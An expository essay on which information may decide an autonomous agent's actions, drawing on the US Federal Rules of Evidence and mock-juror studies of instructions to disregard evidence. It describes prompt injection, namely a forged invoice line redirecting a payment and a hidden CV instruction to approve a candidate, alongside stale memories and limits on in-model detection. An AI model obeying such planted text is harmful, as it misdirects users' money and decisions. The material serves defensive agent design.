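# Relevance and authorization: deciding what information may influence an autonomous agent's actions

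## Information that is relevant but not permitted to decide

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that predicts text, chooses actions on a person's behalf, such as searching a mailbox, opening a document, sending a message or paying a bill. Much of what the agent reads during a task is relevant to what it should do, but only some of it is permitted to decide the action. For example, a supplier's invoice can properly determine how much a customer owes, but it should not redirect the money to a bank account the customer never chose. Courts face a similar difficulty with evidence. A judge may keep a clearly relevant document from the jury, or may let jurors use it on one question but not another.

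### One context for everything

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a text and proposes an action, ordinary software runs the action and adds the result to the text, and the model proposes its next action from the longer text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, describes this input as a list of messages. Each message has a role that records whether it came from OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model's own earlier output, or a tool (a program the model can call). When the agent opens a web page or an invoice, the contents are added to the end of the list as a tool message. Software converts the messages into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context, which the model reads.

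Memory also adds text to the same sequence. Developers give agents a store of notes from earlier sessions, and software copies the notes that look useful into the context. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such memory in their products in 2026, according to *Supersede* (2026), a study of how agents update what they remember. When an agent pays a bill, its context may therefore contain rules from its deployer (the organisation that runs the agent), the user's request, the bill, notes on last year's payments and several emails that happened to match a search.

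The usual design has no barrier between these sources, although the roles suggest one. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) explains why. The model first uses an embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The same table serves every source, so the word "transfer" becomes the same numbers whether it came from the user or the invoice, and nothing marks its origin. In later layers, the model updates its representation at each position with a weighted sum of contributions from other positions. This sum combines trusted and untrusted text, and the model uses the result to choose a tool or recipient.

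From this Pant and colleagues derive a limit. Imagine the best possible detector, which looks at one such representation and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both kinds are equally common, its error rate cannot fall below

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical spreads of representations and 1 when the spreads never overlap. At a distance of 0.9 the best detector still errs one time in twenty. Overlap is certain at the embedding, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. For the deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume it, and that part of the result is only as good as the assumption. Their conclusion concerns guarantees: no safeguard that works wholly inside such a model can promise perfect prevention, however rarely a well-trained model fails in practice. The proof does not reach designs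 that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave the permission for a tool call to a program outside the model.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database can receive a customer's input through a channel whose contents it never executes as commands. A language model has no such channel, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark off outside text with delimiters and warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

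### The invoice

Imagine that an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice, and its user has named account B as the destination. The invoice states the amount due, but one line in it says to send the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but it must take the account from the user. This example comes from *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking an agent's actions before they take effect.

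Information is *relevant* to a decision if knowing it would rationally change the probability of some answer. The line about account C is clearly relevant, because anyone trying to work out where the supplier now banks would think C more likely after reading it. Information is *authorized* if a rule set by the user, the deployer or the law permits it to settle a particular decision. A single payment involves several decisions, since the agent has to choose a tool (a bank transfer rather than an email), a recipient, an amount and perhaps a date. Each component that the rules cover separately is a *decision target*. The invoice is authorized to settle the amount but not the recipient, so a single verdict on whether the invoice is trustworthy would be wrong for one of those targets.

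OpenAI gives a commercial example of the same split. A developer passes a customer's stated preferences to a shop's assistant and tells it to follow them on style but not on substance. The customer wants every reply to end with a set phrase of thanks, and wants the assistant to grant any shipping discount they request. The correct reply refuses free shipping but still ends with the phrase.

Rules of this kind usually refer to *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from and what it was derived from. This record must be kept when the information is copied. If the agent reads the invoice and writes "recipient: account C" in its working notes, the note still derives from the invoice and has no more authority than the invoice does.

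Authorization is also distinct from truth. The supplier may really have moved to account C, and the line may be an honest notice from its bookkeeper. The agent still may not act on it, because the rule specifies who may change the account, and an agent reading the page has no sure way to tell an honest notice from a forged one. Unauthorized evidence therefore need not be false or malicious, as Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. Conversely, a user who mistypes the account number gives the agent a false but fully authorized instruction.

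Authorization also does not follow from access control in the narrow sense, meaning what the agent's tools and credentials make possible. An agent with the password to a bank account can pay anyone, including people the user has not agreed to pay. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that access to a document need not include authority to send it on. They describe an agent that must deliver a report to a partner's approved contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, while a document found along the way asks the agent to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant, but the directory resolves a choice the user has already permitted, whereas the document proposes a wider permission, which only someone with the authority to widen it can grant. Restricting the form of an input does not solve this. An unauthorized source that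 can answer only "yes" or "no" can still cause the release of a confidential draft if its answer decides whether the draft may leave the company.

### A hostile line, a stale note and a forbidden fact

If a fraudster wrote the line about account C, it is a *prompt injection*, text planted in content an agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C illustrates the attack with a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence ordering the model to approve the application. OpenAI gives text in tool results no authority by default. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its Claude models should act, likewise classes instructions inside documents and search results as information rather than commands. It adds that the model should take into account that an email contains instructions.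 The agent therefore may not pay account C on the strength of the line in the invoice, but it may treat that line as a reason to stop and tell the user that the invoice asks for a different account.

A second kind of unauthorized input involves no attacker. Last year the same user told the agent to pay this supplier at account D, and the agent stored the fact. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a memory as stale when the current record on the question withdraws what the memory states. The memory's link to its source is still correct, because the user did name account D. A check that only confirms that the information came from the user will therefore pass it, so the rule must also require that the record be current. Searching the memory store doesn't reliably exclude stale memories either, because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, they can remain highly relevant and so keep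 being retrieved.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures this mistake with 400 scenarios in which new evidence makes something an agent has stored out of date. It found that models often accept an outdated assumption when the user's question takes it for granted, and struggle to recognize that a change in one fact should undo related memories. Progress has been fast, though. *Supersede* cites OpenAI's own test of updating outdated context, on which success rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1%. In the invoice case, the user has named account B, so the conflict with D is at least visible. If the user had written only "pay the usual supplier", the agent might have taken the recipient from the old note, with nothing in the context to contradict it.

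The third input is a true and current fact that the agent is forbidden to use. While searching the mailbox for the invoice, the agent opens a message to the finance director reporting that the supplier is close to insolvency. The company learned this in confidential talks about buying the supplier, under an agreement that bars any other use of the information. The fact is relevant to the payment date, because a customer who fears that a supplier will fail before delivering the rest of an order has a reason to delay payment. Nothing in the message is addressed to the agent or resembles an instruction, so a filter for injected commands would remove nothing.

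The closest evidence on this kind of input comes from fiction. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models that play a character keep the character from using what only the model has read. In one scene, a character who understands no Spanish tells a companion that a mirror is in the warehouse, a fact available only in Spanish. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, gave characters such knowledge, and most did so while correctly stating what the character could perceive. Evidently, a model can describe the boundary and still fail to keep to it. Most proprietary models did keep to it, though two of them complied in one input format and failed in another. Role-playing is quite different from paying a bill, but both place a similar demand on the model, which must write as if it did not know something it has just read.

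### Why the agent cannot simply see less

The surest protection is *exclusion*, which keeps information from the decision-maker altogether. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* recommends that software outside the model decide what each character can access and supply only that information. Exclusion also works for the finance director's message, because an agent that pays bills doesn't need to open that mailbox.

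The agent has to read the invoice to do its job, and the amount is on the same page as the line about account C. A filter could look for the offending line first, but attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and a second language model used as the filter would itself be exposed to the hostile text. Designers also can't forbid outside text from having any influence. Pant and colleagues reject that requirement because it would rule out ordinary question answering, where the text is supposed to shape the answer. Even a ban on following instructions found in documents would go too far for some tasks. OpenAI, for example, expects a coding assistant to act on the guidance that programmers leave in a project's files.

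Deleting the stale note would cause a different problem, because an accountant may later ask where last year's money went. The answer is Account D, even though today's payment should not go there. *PACMI* therefore preserves outdated memories as records but does not let them support current decisions.

These cases call for *limited admission*, which lets the decision-maker use information for one purpose or target but not for others. It can use the invoice to find the amount, and the old note to answer questions about the past. A designer can try to enforce these limits with an instruction to the model or a mechanism around it, but either way has to check how much the information still influences uses that aren't permitted.

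### Measuring the influence that remains

A test of a safeguard needs three conditions. In the *clean* condition the decision-maker never sees the barred information. In the *exposed* condition it sees the information without any warning, and in the *instructed* condition it sees the information with an instruction about how to treat it. Where the safeguard is something other than an instruction, a safeguarded condition takes the place of the instructed one. *Residual influence* is the share of the effect of exposure that remains:

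residual influence = (safeguarded − clean) ÷ (exposed − clean)

In an example with invented numbers, testers run the payment task many times and count how often the agent delays payment to the last permitted day. Without the insolvency message, it does so in 40% of runs, since there can be innocent reasons to pay late. With the message in its context, the figure is 60%, and with the message plus an order to disregard it, 54%. The message added 20 percentage points, of which 14 remain after the order, so residual influence is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The 40% baseline is necessary because the fall from 60% to 54% doesn't by itself show what share of the message's effect the order removed.

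A value of zero means that the safeguarded agent behaves, on average, as if it had never seen the information, and a value of 100% means that the safeguard had no effect. A negative value means that the agent overcorrected, for instance by paying earlier than it would have if it hadn't known about the insolvency. A value above 100% means that the safeguard increased the information's influence.

A tester should establish that exposure had an effect, taking the margin of error into account, before calculating what share of that effect survives the instruction. Suppose the agent delays payment in 40% of clean runs, 41% of exposed runs and 43% of instructed runs. The formula gives 300%, and if the last figure were 39% it would give minus 100%. Both results are meaningless because the denominator is a one-point difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs in each condition, the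 95% margin of error on a difference between two such rates is about 14 points either way. That many runs is enough to detect the 20-point effect in the earlier example, but not to show that the instruction's 6-point reduction was real. With 1,000 runs per condition, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

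## Writing the rule: what courts admit, for what purpose and against whom

The Federal Rules of Evidence have governed trials in United States federal courts since 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the text as amended to December 2024. Many of the rules set out when a jury may hear information that would help answer the question in dispute, and which conclusions that information may support. This makes them a useful model for deciding which sources may determine which parts of an agent's payment.

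### From relevance to admission

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the outcome. This threshold is low. In a trial about a road accident, a receipt for two beers bought an hour earlier is relevant, although it proves little alone. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible, meaning that the jury may hear and weigh it, unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise. Irrelevant evidence is never admissible.

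Rule 403 gives judges a general power to exclude relevant evidence if its probative value, meaning its strength as proof, is "substantially outweighed" by dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing or misleading the jury, and wasting time. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it tempts jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as disgust at something a defendant did years ago, but not when it hurts a party only because it is convincing. The word "substantially" favours admission, because the jury still hears the evidence when its value and its danger are about equal.

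### One purpose but not another

Several rules bar one use of a piece of evidence but allow others. If a company offers $50,000 to settle a claim, Rule 408 bars the claimant from using the offer to prove that the claim is valid or worth that much. But if the claimant accuses the company of stalling, the company may use the offer to rebut the accusation. Rule 411 treats insurance the same way. Jurors may not infer from a truck driver's insurance that the driver was careless, but the policy can help show who owned the truck.

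Rule 404(b) applies this method to a person's other crimes. A prosecutor may not use an earlier crime to show that the defendant has a criminal character and therefore probably committed the one charged. The same crime may be admissible to prove something else, such as motive, knowledge or identity. The prosecutor must normally give written notice before trial, stating the permitted purpose and the reasoning that supports it.

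Suppose a defendant is on trial for burning down a warehouse. The defendant has a conviction for an earlier arson, which involved a homemade timer, and left prison four years ago.

| Inference from the earlier arson | May the jury draw it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant set a fire before, so probably set this one. | No | 404(b)(1) bars reasoning from character to conduct. |
| The defendant knew how to build the timer found in the warehouse. | Yes, if the judge admits the evidence for this purpose | 404(b)(2) allows proof of knowledge, subject to 403. |
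| Both fires involved the same unusual timer, so the same person set them. | Yes, if the judge admits the evidence for this purpose | 404(b)(2) allows proof of identity, subject to 403. |
| The defendant has committed a serious crime, so the defendant's testimony deserves less belief. | Only if the defendant testifies and the judge finds that the conviction's value on this point outweighs its prejudicial effect | 609(a)(1)(B) protects defendants who testify. |

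The test in the last row is stricter than Rule 403. If value and prejudice are equal, it excludes a defendant's conviction, while Rule 403 would admit a similar conviction of another witness. Once more than ten years have passed since a witness's conviction or release, whichever is later, the conviction's value must *substantially* outweigh its prejudice.

Judges don't always apply these tests well. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, reviewed the case law on defendants' convictions and found that many courts had wrongly admitted convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. In May 2026 it recommended that the value of such a conviction should have to substantially outweigh its prejudicial effect, whatever the conviction's age. The proposal has since stalled. According to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's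 Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the executive arm of the federal courts' policy-making body, the Judicial Conference, intervened, and the Justice Department withdrew its support. Even trained people can evidently misapply a test that depends on weighing, which is a reason to give an agent fixed permissions where possible.

Rule 105 covers limited admission in general. When evidence is admissible for one purpose or against one party but not another, the judge must, if a party asks in time, restrict it to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, distinguishes this limiting instruction from an instruction to disregard, which a judge gives after jurors have heard something wholly inadmissible.

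The limit "against one party" matters when two people are on trial together. If one told a friend about the crime, the jury may generally use the statement against the speaker but often not against the other defendant. When a confession names the other defendant, an instruction limiting its use may not be enough, and a stronger remedy may be required. The judge can also exclude evidence entirely under Rule 403 when its permitted use isn't worth the risk. The commentary to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 105*, a state rule with the same content, calls total exclusion a harsh remedy for evidence that has some value.

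### Hearsay and provenance

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Suppose a mechanic told a driver that the car's brakes were failing. The remark is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that the brakes were failing, but not if the party offers it to prove that the driver had been warned, because the warning put the driver on notice whether or not the mechanic was right. The main objection to hearsay is that nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker.

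Many exceptions to the hearsay rule depend on provenance. A business record, for example, is admissible under Rule 803(6) if it meets these conditions:

- someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
- the business kept it in the course of its regular activity, and made such records as a regular practice;
- a qualified witness or a certificate confirms all this;
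- the opposing party does not show that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy.

Under Rule 805, if a clerk's record reports what a customer said, the record and the customer's remark each need their own hearsay exception. The clerk's reliability doesn't make the customer's remark admissible. Likewise, an agent's accurate note of what an invoice says has no more authority than the invoice.

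Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party may use a statement against an opponent if the opponent authorized the speaker to make it. The judge must consider the statement itself when deciding whether the speaker had that authority, but the statement alone isn't enough to prove it. By the same reasoning, an invoice that reads "your finance department has approved this change of account" cannot be the only proof of the approval.

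The courts have recently abandoned one distinction between permitted and forbidden uses. Suppose a witness told the police that a car was red, and later testifies that it was blue. Under the older text, which the House Judiciary Committee prints, jurors could use the earlier statement to doubt the testimony, but could use it as proof that the car was red only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at a formal proceeding or in a deposition. An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered to take effect on 1 December 2026 removes that condition. The hearsay rule no longer prevents jurors from using the statement for both purposes if the witness testifies and can be cross-examined about it.

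The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) had two main reasons for the change. The witness is in court to answer questions, so the usual objection to hearsay does not apply. The old rule also required judges, in virtually all trials, to give a limiting instruction "difficult for lay jurors to understand and thus follow." The committee accepted that sworn statements are probably more reliable, but noted that the witness is now under oath and can explain the inconsistency. Two members dissented.

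The author of an agent's rule faces a similar choice. Permitting a source for only one purpose helps only if the decision-maker can keep that purpose separate from the forbidden ones. If it can't, the author must either exclude the source or allow the wider use, depending on how much harm the wider use would do.

### Protecting accuracy and protecting something else

Courts exclude relevant evidence for two kinds of reasons. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, call an exclusionary rule "intrinsic" if it is meant to make findings more accurate, and "extrinsic" if it protects some other interest, whatever the effect on accuracy.

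The hearsay rule mainly protects accuracy, since jurors might give too much weight to a remark that no one can test. Attorney-client privilege instead protects people's ability to speak freely to a lawyer. Courts also exclude evidence from many illegal searches, mainly to deter the police from carrying them out. Drugs are equally good evidence whether or not the search that found them was legal, so excluding them can make the verdict less accurate.

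Some rules rest on both grounds. An offer to settle may show only that a company wants peace, which makes it weak proof that the claim is valid. Parties will also negotiate more freely if nobody can later use their offers against them. Wistrich and colleagues class Rule 408, which covers such offers, as extrinsic because its drafters found the second reason more consistently persuasive. They cite Rule 403 as an intrinsic rule, though it is also mixed, since a judge may use it simply to save time. The official comment to Minnesota's similar *Rule 403* lists policy, fairness and convenience among the considerations to weigh against probative value.

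The reason for excluding evidence matters to the person who has to ignore it. Jurors who want to reach the right verdict have their own reason to ignore misleading evidence, but ignoring reliable evidence means accepting a greater risk of a wrong verdict for the sake of an interest outside the case. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be better than jurors at following both kinds of rule, because experience might help them discount misleading evidence and understanding a policy rule's purpose might make them more willing to follow it.

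Both kinds of bar apply to the invoice agent. The bar on last year's note about account D protects accuracy, and a model that reasons well should often reach the same result without it. The bar on the message about the supplier's insolvency protects a promise of confidentiality. Better reasoning does not protect that promise and might reveal more ways to use the information.

The ground for a bar also determines what can lift it. Proof that a record is reliable can satisfy an accuracy rule, as with business records in court, but proof that the supplier is close to insolvency would not release the company from its promise. The bar on account C has both grounds, because it guards against forgery and reserves the choice of account for the user. If someone phones the supplier and confirms the new account, that resolves the concern about forgery, but the user still has to agree to the change.

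### The judge as gatekeeper

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible. The evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not bind the judge in making this decision, so the judge may consult material that the jury could not hear. The exception for privilege fits the distinction between the two grounds. A judge may be able to discount an unreliable statement, but reading a private conversation between lawyer and client already intrudes on the interest that privilege protects.

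Under Rule 103(d), the judge must do what is practicable to keep jurors from learning of inadmissible evidence in any way. If the parties dispute whether a confession is admissible, Rule 104(c) requires the judge to hold the hearing where the jury cannot hear it. The judge therefore sees the disputed evidence, and the jury sees it only if the judge admits it.

To rule, the judge often has to settle facts, such as whether a business made a record at the time of the event. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that the party offering the evidence must show that such facts are more likely than not, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1987. The committee proposes adding this standard to the text of Rule 104. The standard is lower when the relevance of evidence depends on another fact. For example, the mechanic's warning shows what the driver knew only if the driver heard it. If a jury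 could reasonably find that the driver heard it, the judge may admit the warning and leave that question to the jurors.

In a trial without a jury, the same judge decides what evidence to admit and reaches the verdict, despite having heard the excluded evidence. The usual agent design is similar, because a single model reads the invoice, decides whether the line about account C should count, and chooses the recipient. To copy a jury trial, a designer would have to put the gatekeeper outside the model that chooses the action. The gatekeeper would also need reliable information about provenance, such as which system delivered a document and when, because a document's stated origin may be false.

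### An authorization table for the invoice

Liao and colleagues offer a method for writing an agent's rule. For every combination of source and decision target, they judge two things separately: whether the source has the authority to determine the target, and whether its content supports the proposed answer, offers a competing one, or does neither. A source that lacks authority does not gain it by agreeing with the right answer. In their example of an agent sending a contract by email, an outdated address competes with the correct recipient but not with the decision to send an email.

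The table below covers only authority, so the deployer can write most of it before the agent reads any documents. It assumes the user has written "pay this invoice to account B". The deployer's policy is to pay on the due date unless the user chooses another, and to require approval for any payment above $5,000. "Limit" means a source may rule out some choices but may not make the choice.

| Source | Tool | Recipient | Amount | Date | Stopping to ask the user |
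|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes: the user asked for a payment. | Yes: the user named account B. | Yes: the user may state a sum or rely on the invoice. | Yes: the user may choose a date. | Yes: the user may ask to confirm first. |
| Deployer's policy | Limit: it permits only the company's bank service. | Limit: it may block an account. | Limit: it sets the $5,000 threshold. | Yes: it supplies the date when the user gives none. | Yes: large payments need approval. |
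| Invoice | No: suppliers do not choose the agent's tools. | No: only the user may choose the account. | Yes: the user asked to pay this bill. | Yes: the policy refers to its due date. | Yes: a different account number is a warning sign. |
| Last year's note (account D) | No: it records a finished task. | No: the user has since named account B. | No: it concerns another bill. | No: that due date has passed. | Yes: a change of account may deserve a question. |
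| Confidential email about insolvency | No: the agreement forbids using it here. | No: the agreement covers the choice of account too. | No: withholding part of the sum would be a use. | No: delaying payment would be a use. | No: the question could reveal the secret. |

The last column works like Rule 404(b), since the invoice cannot determine the recipient but can still prompt a question about it. The confidential email may not be used even to prompt a question, because pausing because of the insolvency would itself use the information. The email's row has a "no" in every cell, so it is the clearest case for exclusion.

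Any source missing from the table should be treated as having a "no" in every column. This default is the opposite of Rule 402's, which admits relevant evidence unless something bars it. The agent's default is stricter because lawyers select what to put before a court and their opponents can answer it, whereas an agent may read text from anyone who can send it an email.

The table also needs an order of precedence. The user and the invoice both have authority over the amount of a payment, so if the user asks to pay $4,000 and the invoice is for $4,200, the rule might give the user's figure priority or require the agent to ask. Careful people applying the same written rule can still disagree about some labels.

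### Where the comparison is weak

Admissibility is a weaker status than authorization. A jury can give an admitted receipt no weight, and it usually hears competing evidence from the other side. When a source is authorized to settle a target, the agent may act on it without weighing it against other evidence. A "yes" in the table therefore calls for more caution than a judge's decision to admit a document.

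Courts also rely on opposing parties to notice problems. Under Rule 103, a party can generally appeal a judge's decision to admit evidence only if it objected in time and stated the specific ground. The limiting instruction in Rule 105 likewise depends on a request. When an agent opens an invoice at night, nobody is present to object on the user's behalf, so the system has to detect the problem itself.

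A judge rules on specific evidence in one trial, after hearing argument about it, but whoever writes an authorization table has to anticipate the cases. Software may then apply a single cell of that table to thousands of payments, repeating any mistake in it, although one correction will fix the rule for all later payments.

Appeal courts can correct errors in admitting or excluding evidence, but they seldom overturn a verdict because of one. In 1990, when federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials a year, appeal courts reversed 30 verdicts for such errors, according to a count cited by Wistrich and colleagues. Judges had wrongly admitted evidence in 16 of those cases and wrongly excluded it in 14. Some rulings almost never reach an appeal court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that a defendant can challenge a decision to admit a prior conviction under Rule 609 only by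 testifying at trial, which the decision itself discourages. Still, an appeal court can order a new trial, whereas a company that discovers a wrong payment may be unable to get the money back.

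## How well jurors disregard what they have heard

When jurors hear barred evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it, or to use it only for its permitted purpose, rather than restart the trial. Appeal courts presume that jurors obey, but many lawyers doubt it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court called the idea that instructions overcome prejudice "unmitigated fiction". Since the 1950s psychologists have tested whether jurors follow such instructions by using mock jurors, people who read, hear or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict.

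### The average of 48 studies

The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, which pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts towards the side it favoured, and an instruction to ignore the evidence did not eliminate this effect. The remaining effect was small on average but appeared reliably across the studies. This conclusion covers only evidence that made an impression on jurors, and some inadmissible evidence does not.

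The remaining influence varied with what the judge said. It was larger when the judge gave no reason for excluding prosecution evidence or explained that the police had obtained it illegally. It was smaller when the judge called the evidence unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. It was also smaller when the judge gave a general reminder at the end of the trial and when jurors deliberated, although only four tests measured verdicts after deliberation. These are mostly comparisons between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns jurors to different instructions.

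Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence carried more weight when it had been contested and the judge allowed it. An objection apparently draws attention to the evidence it is meant to keep out. An instruction to disregard normally follows an objection, so an experiment that adds both at once measures their combined effect.

Lawyers draw different lessons from this meta-analysis. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, which reproduces part of a brief asking courts to edit detectives' opinions out of recorded interrogations, cites a passage from it as proof that limiting instructions are inadequate. Sklansky cites the same passage as proof that instructions work, though imperfectly. The two readings can both be right, because an instruction can reduce the influence of what jurors have heard without eliminating it.

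### An order that raised the award

The best-known example of an instruction making matters worse comes from Broeder (1959), in *The University of Chicago Jury Project*. Researchers played a recorded mock trial to thirty juries made up of people who were on jury duty at the time. A stenographer had been hurt in a car accident and was suing the other driver. The juries heard one of three versions of the driver's testimony about insurance, and those that found for the stenographer decided how much to award:

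| What the jury heard | Average award |
|---|---|
| The driver has no insurance. | $33,000 |
| The driver is insured, and nobody objects. | $37,000 |
| The driver is insured, the defence objects, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. | $46,000 |

Broeder concluded that the objection and the order had made jurors more aware of the insurance. The order did stop them from discussing it during deliberations, so their silence did not show that they had disregarded it.

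These averages cannot measure how much influence remained after jurors were told to disregard the insurance, because every group heard something about insurance. Jurors in the first group learned that the driver had none, and may have lowered the award out of sympathy. The samples were also small. If the researchers divided the juries evenly, each average comes from only about ten juries, and one generous jury could move it by thousands of dollars. Broeder, who was summarizing work done largely by colleagues, called the project's findings tentative and did not report how widely the awards varied.

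### Prior convictions

Many later experiments used a defendant's criminal record, which courts often admit only to help jurors decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony. Wissler and Saks (1985) gave mock jurors a limiting instruction to that effect. They concluded that learning of a record made jurors more likely to convict and that the instruction did not appear to correct this. The title of their article, *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, became a common summary of the field. However, because they compared these jurors with jurors who had heard of no record, they could show that some influence remained after the instruction, but not whether the instruction had reduced it.

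An earlier study at the London School of Economics, by Cornish and Sealy (1973), found the opposite in two invented cases, a rape and a theft. A criminal record made a guilty verdict more likely only if the earlier offence was similar to the one charged, and an instruction to disregard the record removed the effect completely. Sklansky found that later authors often misreported this study. Some wrote that the instruction had worked in only one of the two cases, and others wrote that it had worked slightly or not at all.

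Recent work raises doubts about whether a criminal record has much effect on jurors to begin with. For *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) ran online experiments with 1,432 people in the United States. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence in the case of a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The case was deliberately ambiguous, with six points on each side. The researchers had planned to compare ways of undoing the bias that a criminal record creates, but they could not produce the bias. They tried five versions in which a co-worker or a police officer revealed earlier suspicions or convictions, including one for a theft at the same workplace. None produced a statistically significant increase in the rate of guilty verdicts, and in three the rate was lower than among people who had heard nothing about the man's past.

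The results do not prove that a record is harmless. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around 15 percentage points, so any single version could have missed a modest effect. The five versions together are better evidence that the effect in this case was small, because their results did not point in a consistent direction.

### Unreliable evidence and illegally obtained evidence

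Kassin and Sommers (1997) tested whether a judge's reason for excluding evidence affects how well jurors disregard it. The 81 mock jurors considered a case that included an incriminating wiretap recording of a telephone call. Jurors disregarded the recording when they learned that the judge had excluded it because it was unreliable, but they did so less consistently when the reason was that the police had obtained it illegally. The recording was equally incriminating in both groups, but the judge's reason gave only the first group cause to doubt what the recording seemed to prove.

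After their attempt with criminal records failed, Engel and colleagues tried a wiretap recording in which the defendant admitted taking the money. This had an immediate effect. Four more groups heard the recording and then received a safeguard. The rates below are calculated from the odds of a guilty verdict that the researchers report.

| Condition | Guilty verdicts | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|
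| No wiretap (clean) | 56% | |
| Wiretap, no instruction (exposed) | 94% | 100% |
| Told to disregard it | 82% | about 70% |
| Told that the recording violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% | about 70% |
| Told that disregarding it is hard, and asked to make an effort | 75% | about 50% |
| Offered $0.50 for matching the majority verdict of people who had not heard it | 75% | about 50% |

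All four safeguards reduced guilty verdicts, but none brought them down to the clean rate. Explaining the constitutional rights involved worked no better than a plain order, which fits Kassin and Sommers's finding that illegality is a weak reason for jurors to ignore convincing evidence. The two better safeguards differed from the two worse ones by about 7 points, well within the margin of error for groups of this size, so the table can't be used to rank them.

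The researchers recruited the clean, exposed and instructed groups at different times instead of randomly assigning people from a single pool, which weakens the design. The evidence that the wiretap affected verdicts is still strong, because they repeated the comparison between the clean and exposed groups within one wave of recruitment. In a version of the case that added a charge of arson, the recording raised guilty verdicts from 53% to 95%. The estimates of how much each safeguard reduced this effect are less certain.

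The bonus is also an imperfect test of willingness. Among people who had not heard the wiretap, 56% voted guilty, so a guilty vote earned the bonus. A participant who correctly predicted how that group voted, and cared only about the money, would have voted guilty too.

Four decades of experiments on confessions produced conflicting results, so Mindthoff, Ferreira and Meissner (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of confessions and the safeguards against them, *The effect of confession evidence on jurors' verdict decisions*. In Kassin and Sukel (1997), student jurors read a murder trial in which the police had extracted a confession under high or low pressure. The students recognized that the high-pressure confession was less voluntary, correctly remembered the judge's ruling on it, and reported that it had influenced them less. It still raised the conviction rate, even when the judge had struck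 it from the record. Jurors' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether they followed an instruction.

Explaining why evidence is inadmissible does not always help jurors disregard it. Pickel (1995) found that jurors ignored inadmissible hearsay with or without a legal explanation, but ignored a prior conviction only when the judge did not explain the ruling. An explanation can remind jurors why the evidence is tempting to use, and some explanations are unpersuasive.

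### Suspicion, promises and advice

Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) ran two experiments, described in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), that gave jurors a reason to distrust whoever had introduced the evidence. In the first, jurors who had seen damaging news about a defendant also read an article in which the defence lawyer questioned the newspapers' motives for printing it. In the second, the defence lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony by questioning why the prosecutor had brought it up. In both, suspicious jurors convicted at about the same rate as jurors who had never seen or heard the damaging information. A defence lawyer could use this method in a closing argument, but a judge could not, because judges must appear impartial.

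Sandberg and colleagues combined suspicion with three other ideas and tested the package in two studies. Participants read about a man charged with second-degree murder after a shooting in a bar, who said he had acted in self-defence. They also learned of an old conviction that the judge told them to disregard. The four additions were:

- suspicion, in which the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak;
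- a substantive reason, in which the judge explained that the law considers old convictions less relevant than recent ones;
- a commitment, made before the trial, to disregard any inadmissible evidence;
- a request for advice that might help future jurors do the same.

Study 1 assigned 322 people to the sixteen possible combinations, from none of the additions to all four. People who received all four had a 60% chance of voting not guilty, compared with 48% for people who received none. Of the fifteen separate and combined effects that the researchers tested, only the interaction of all four was statistically significant (p = 0.03; chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 3% of the time).

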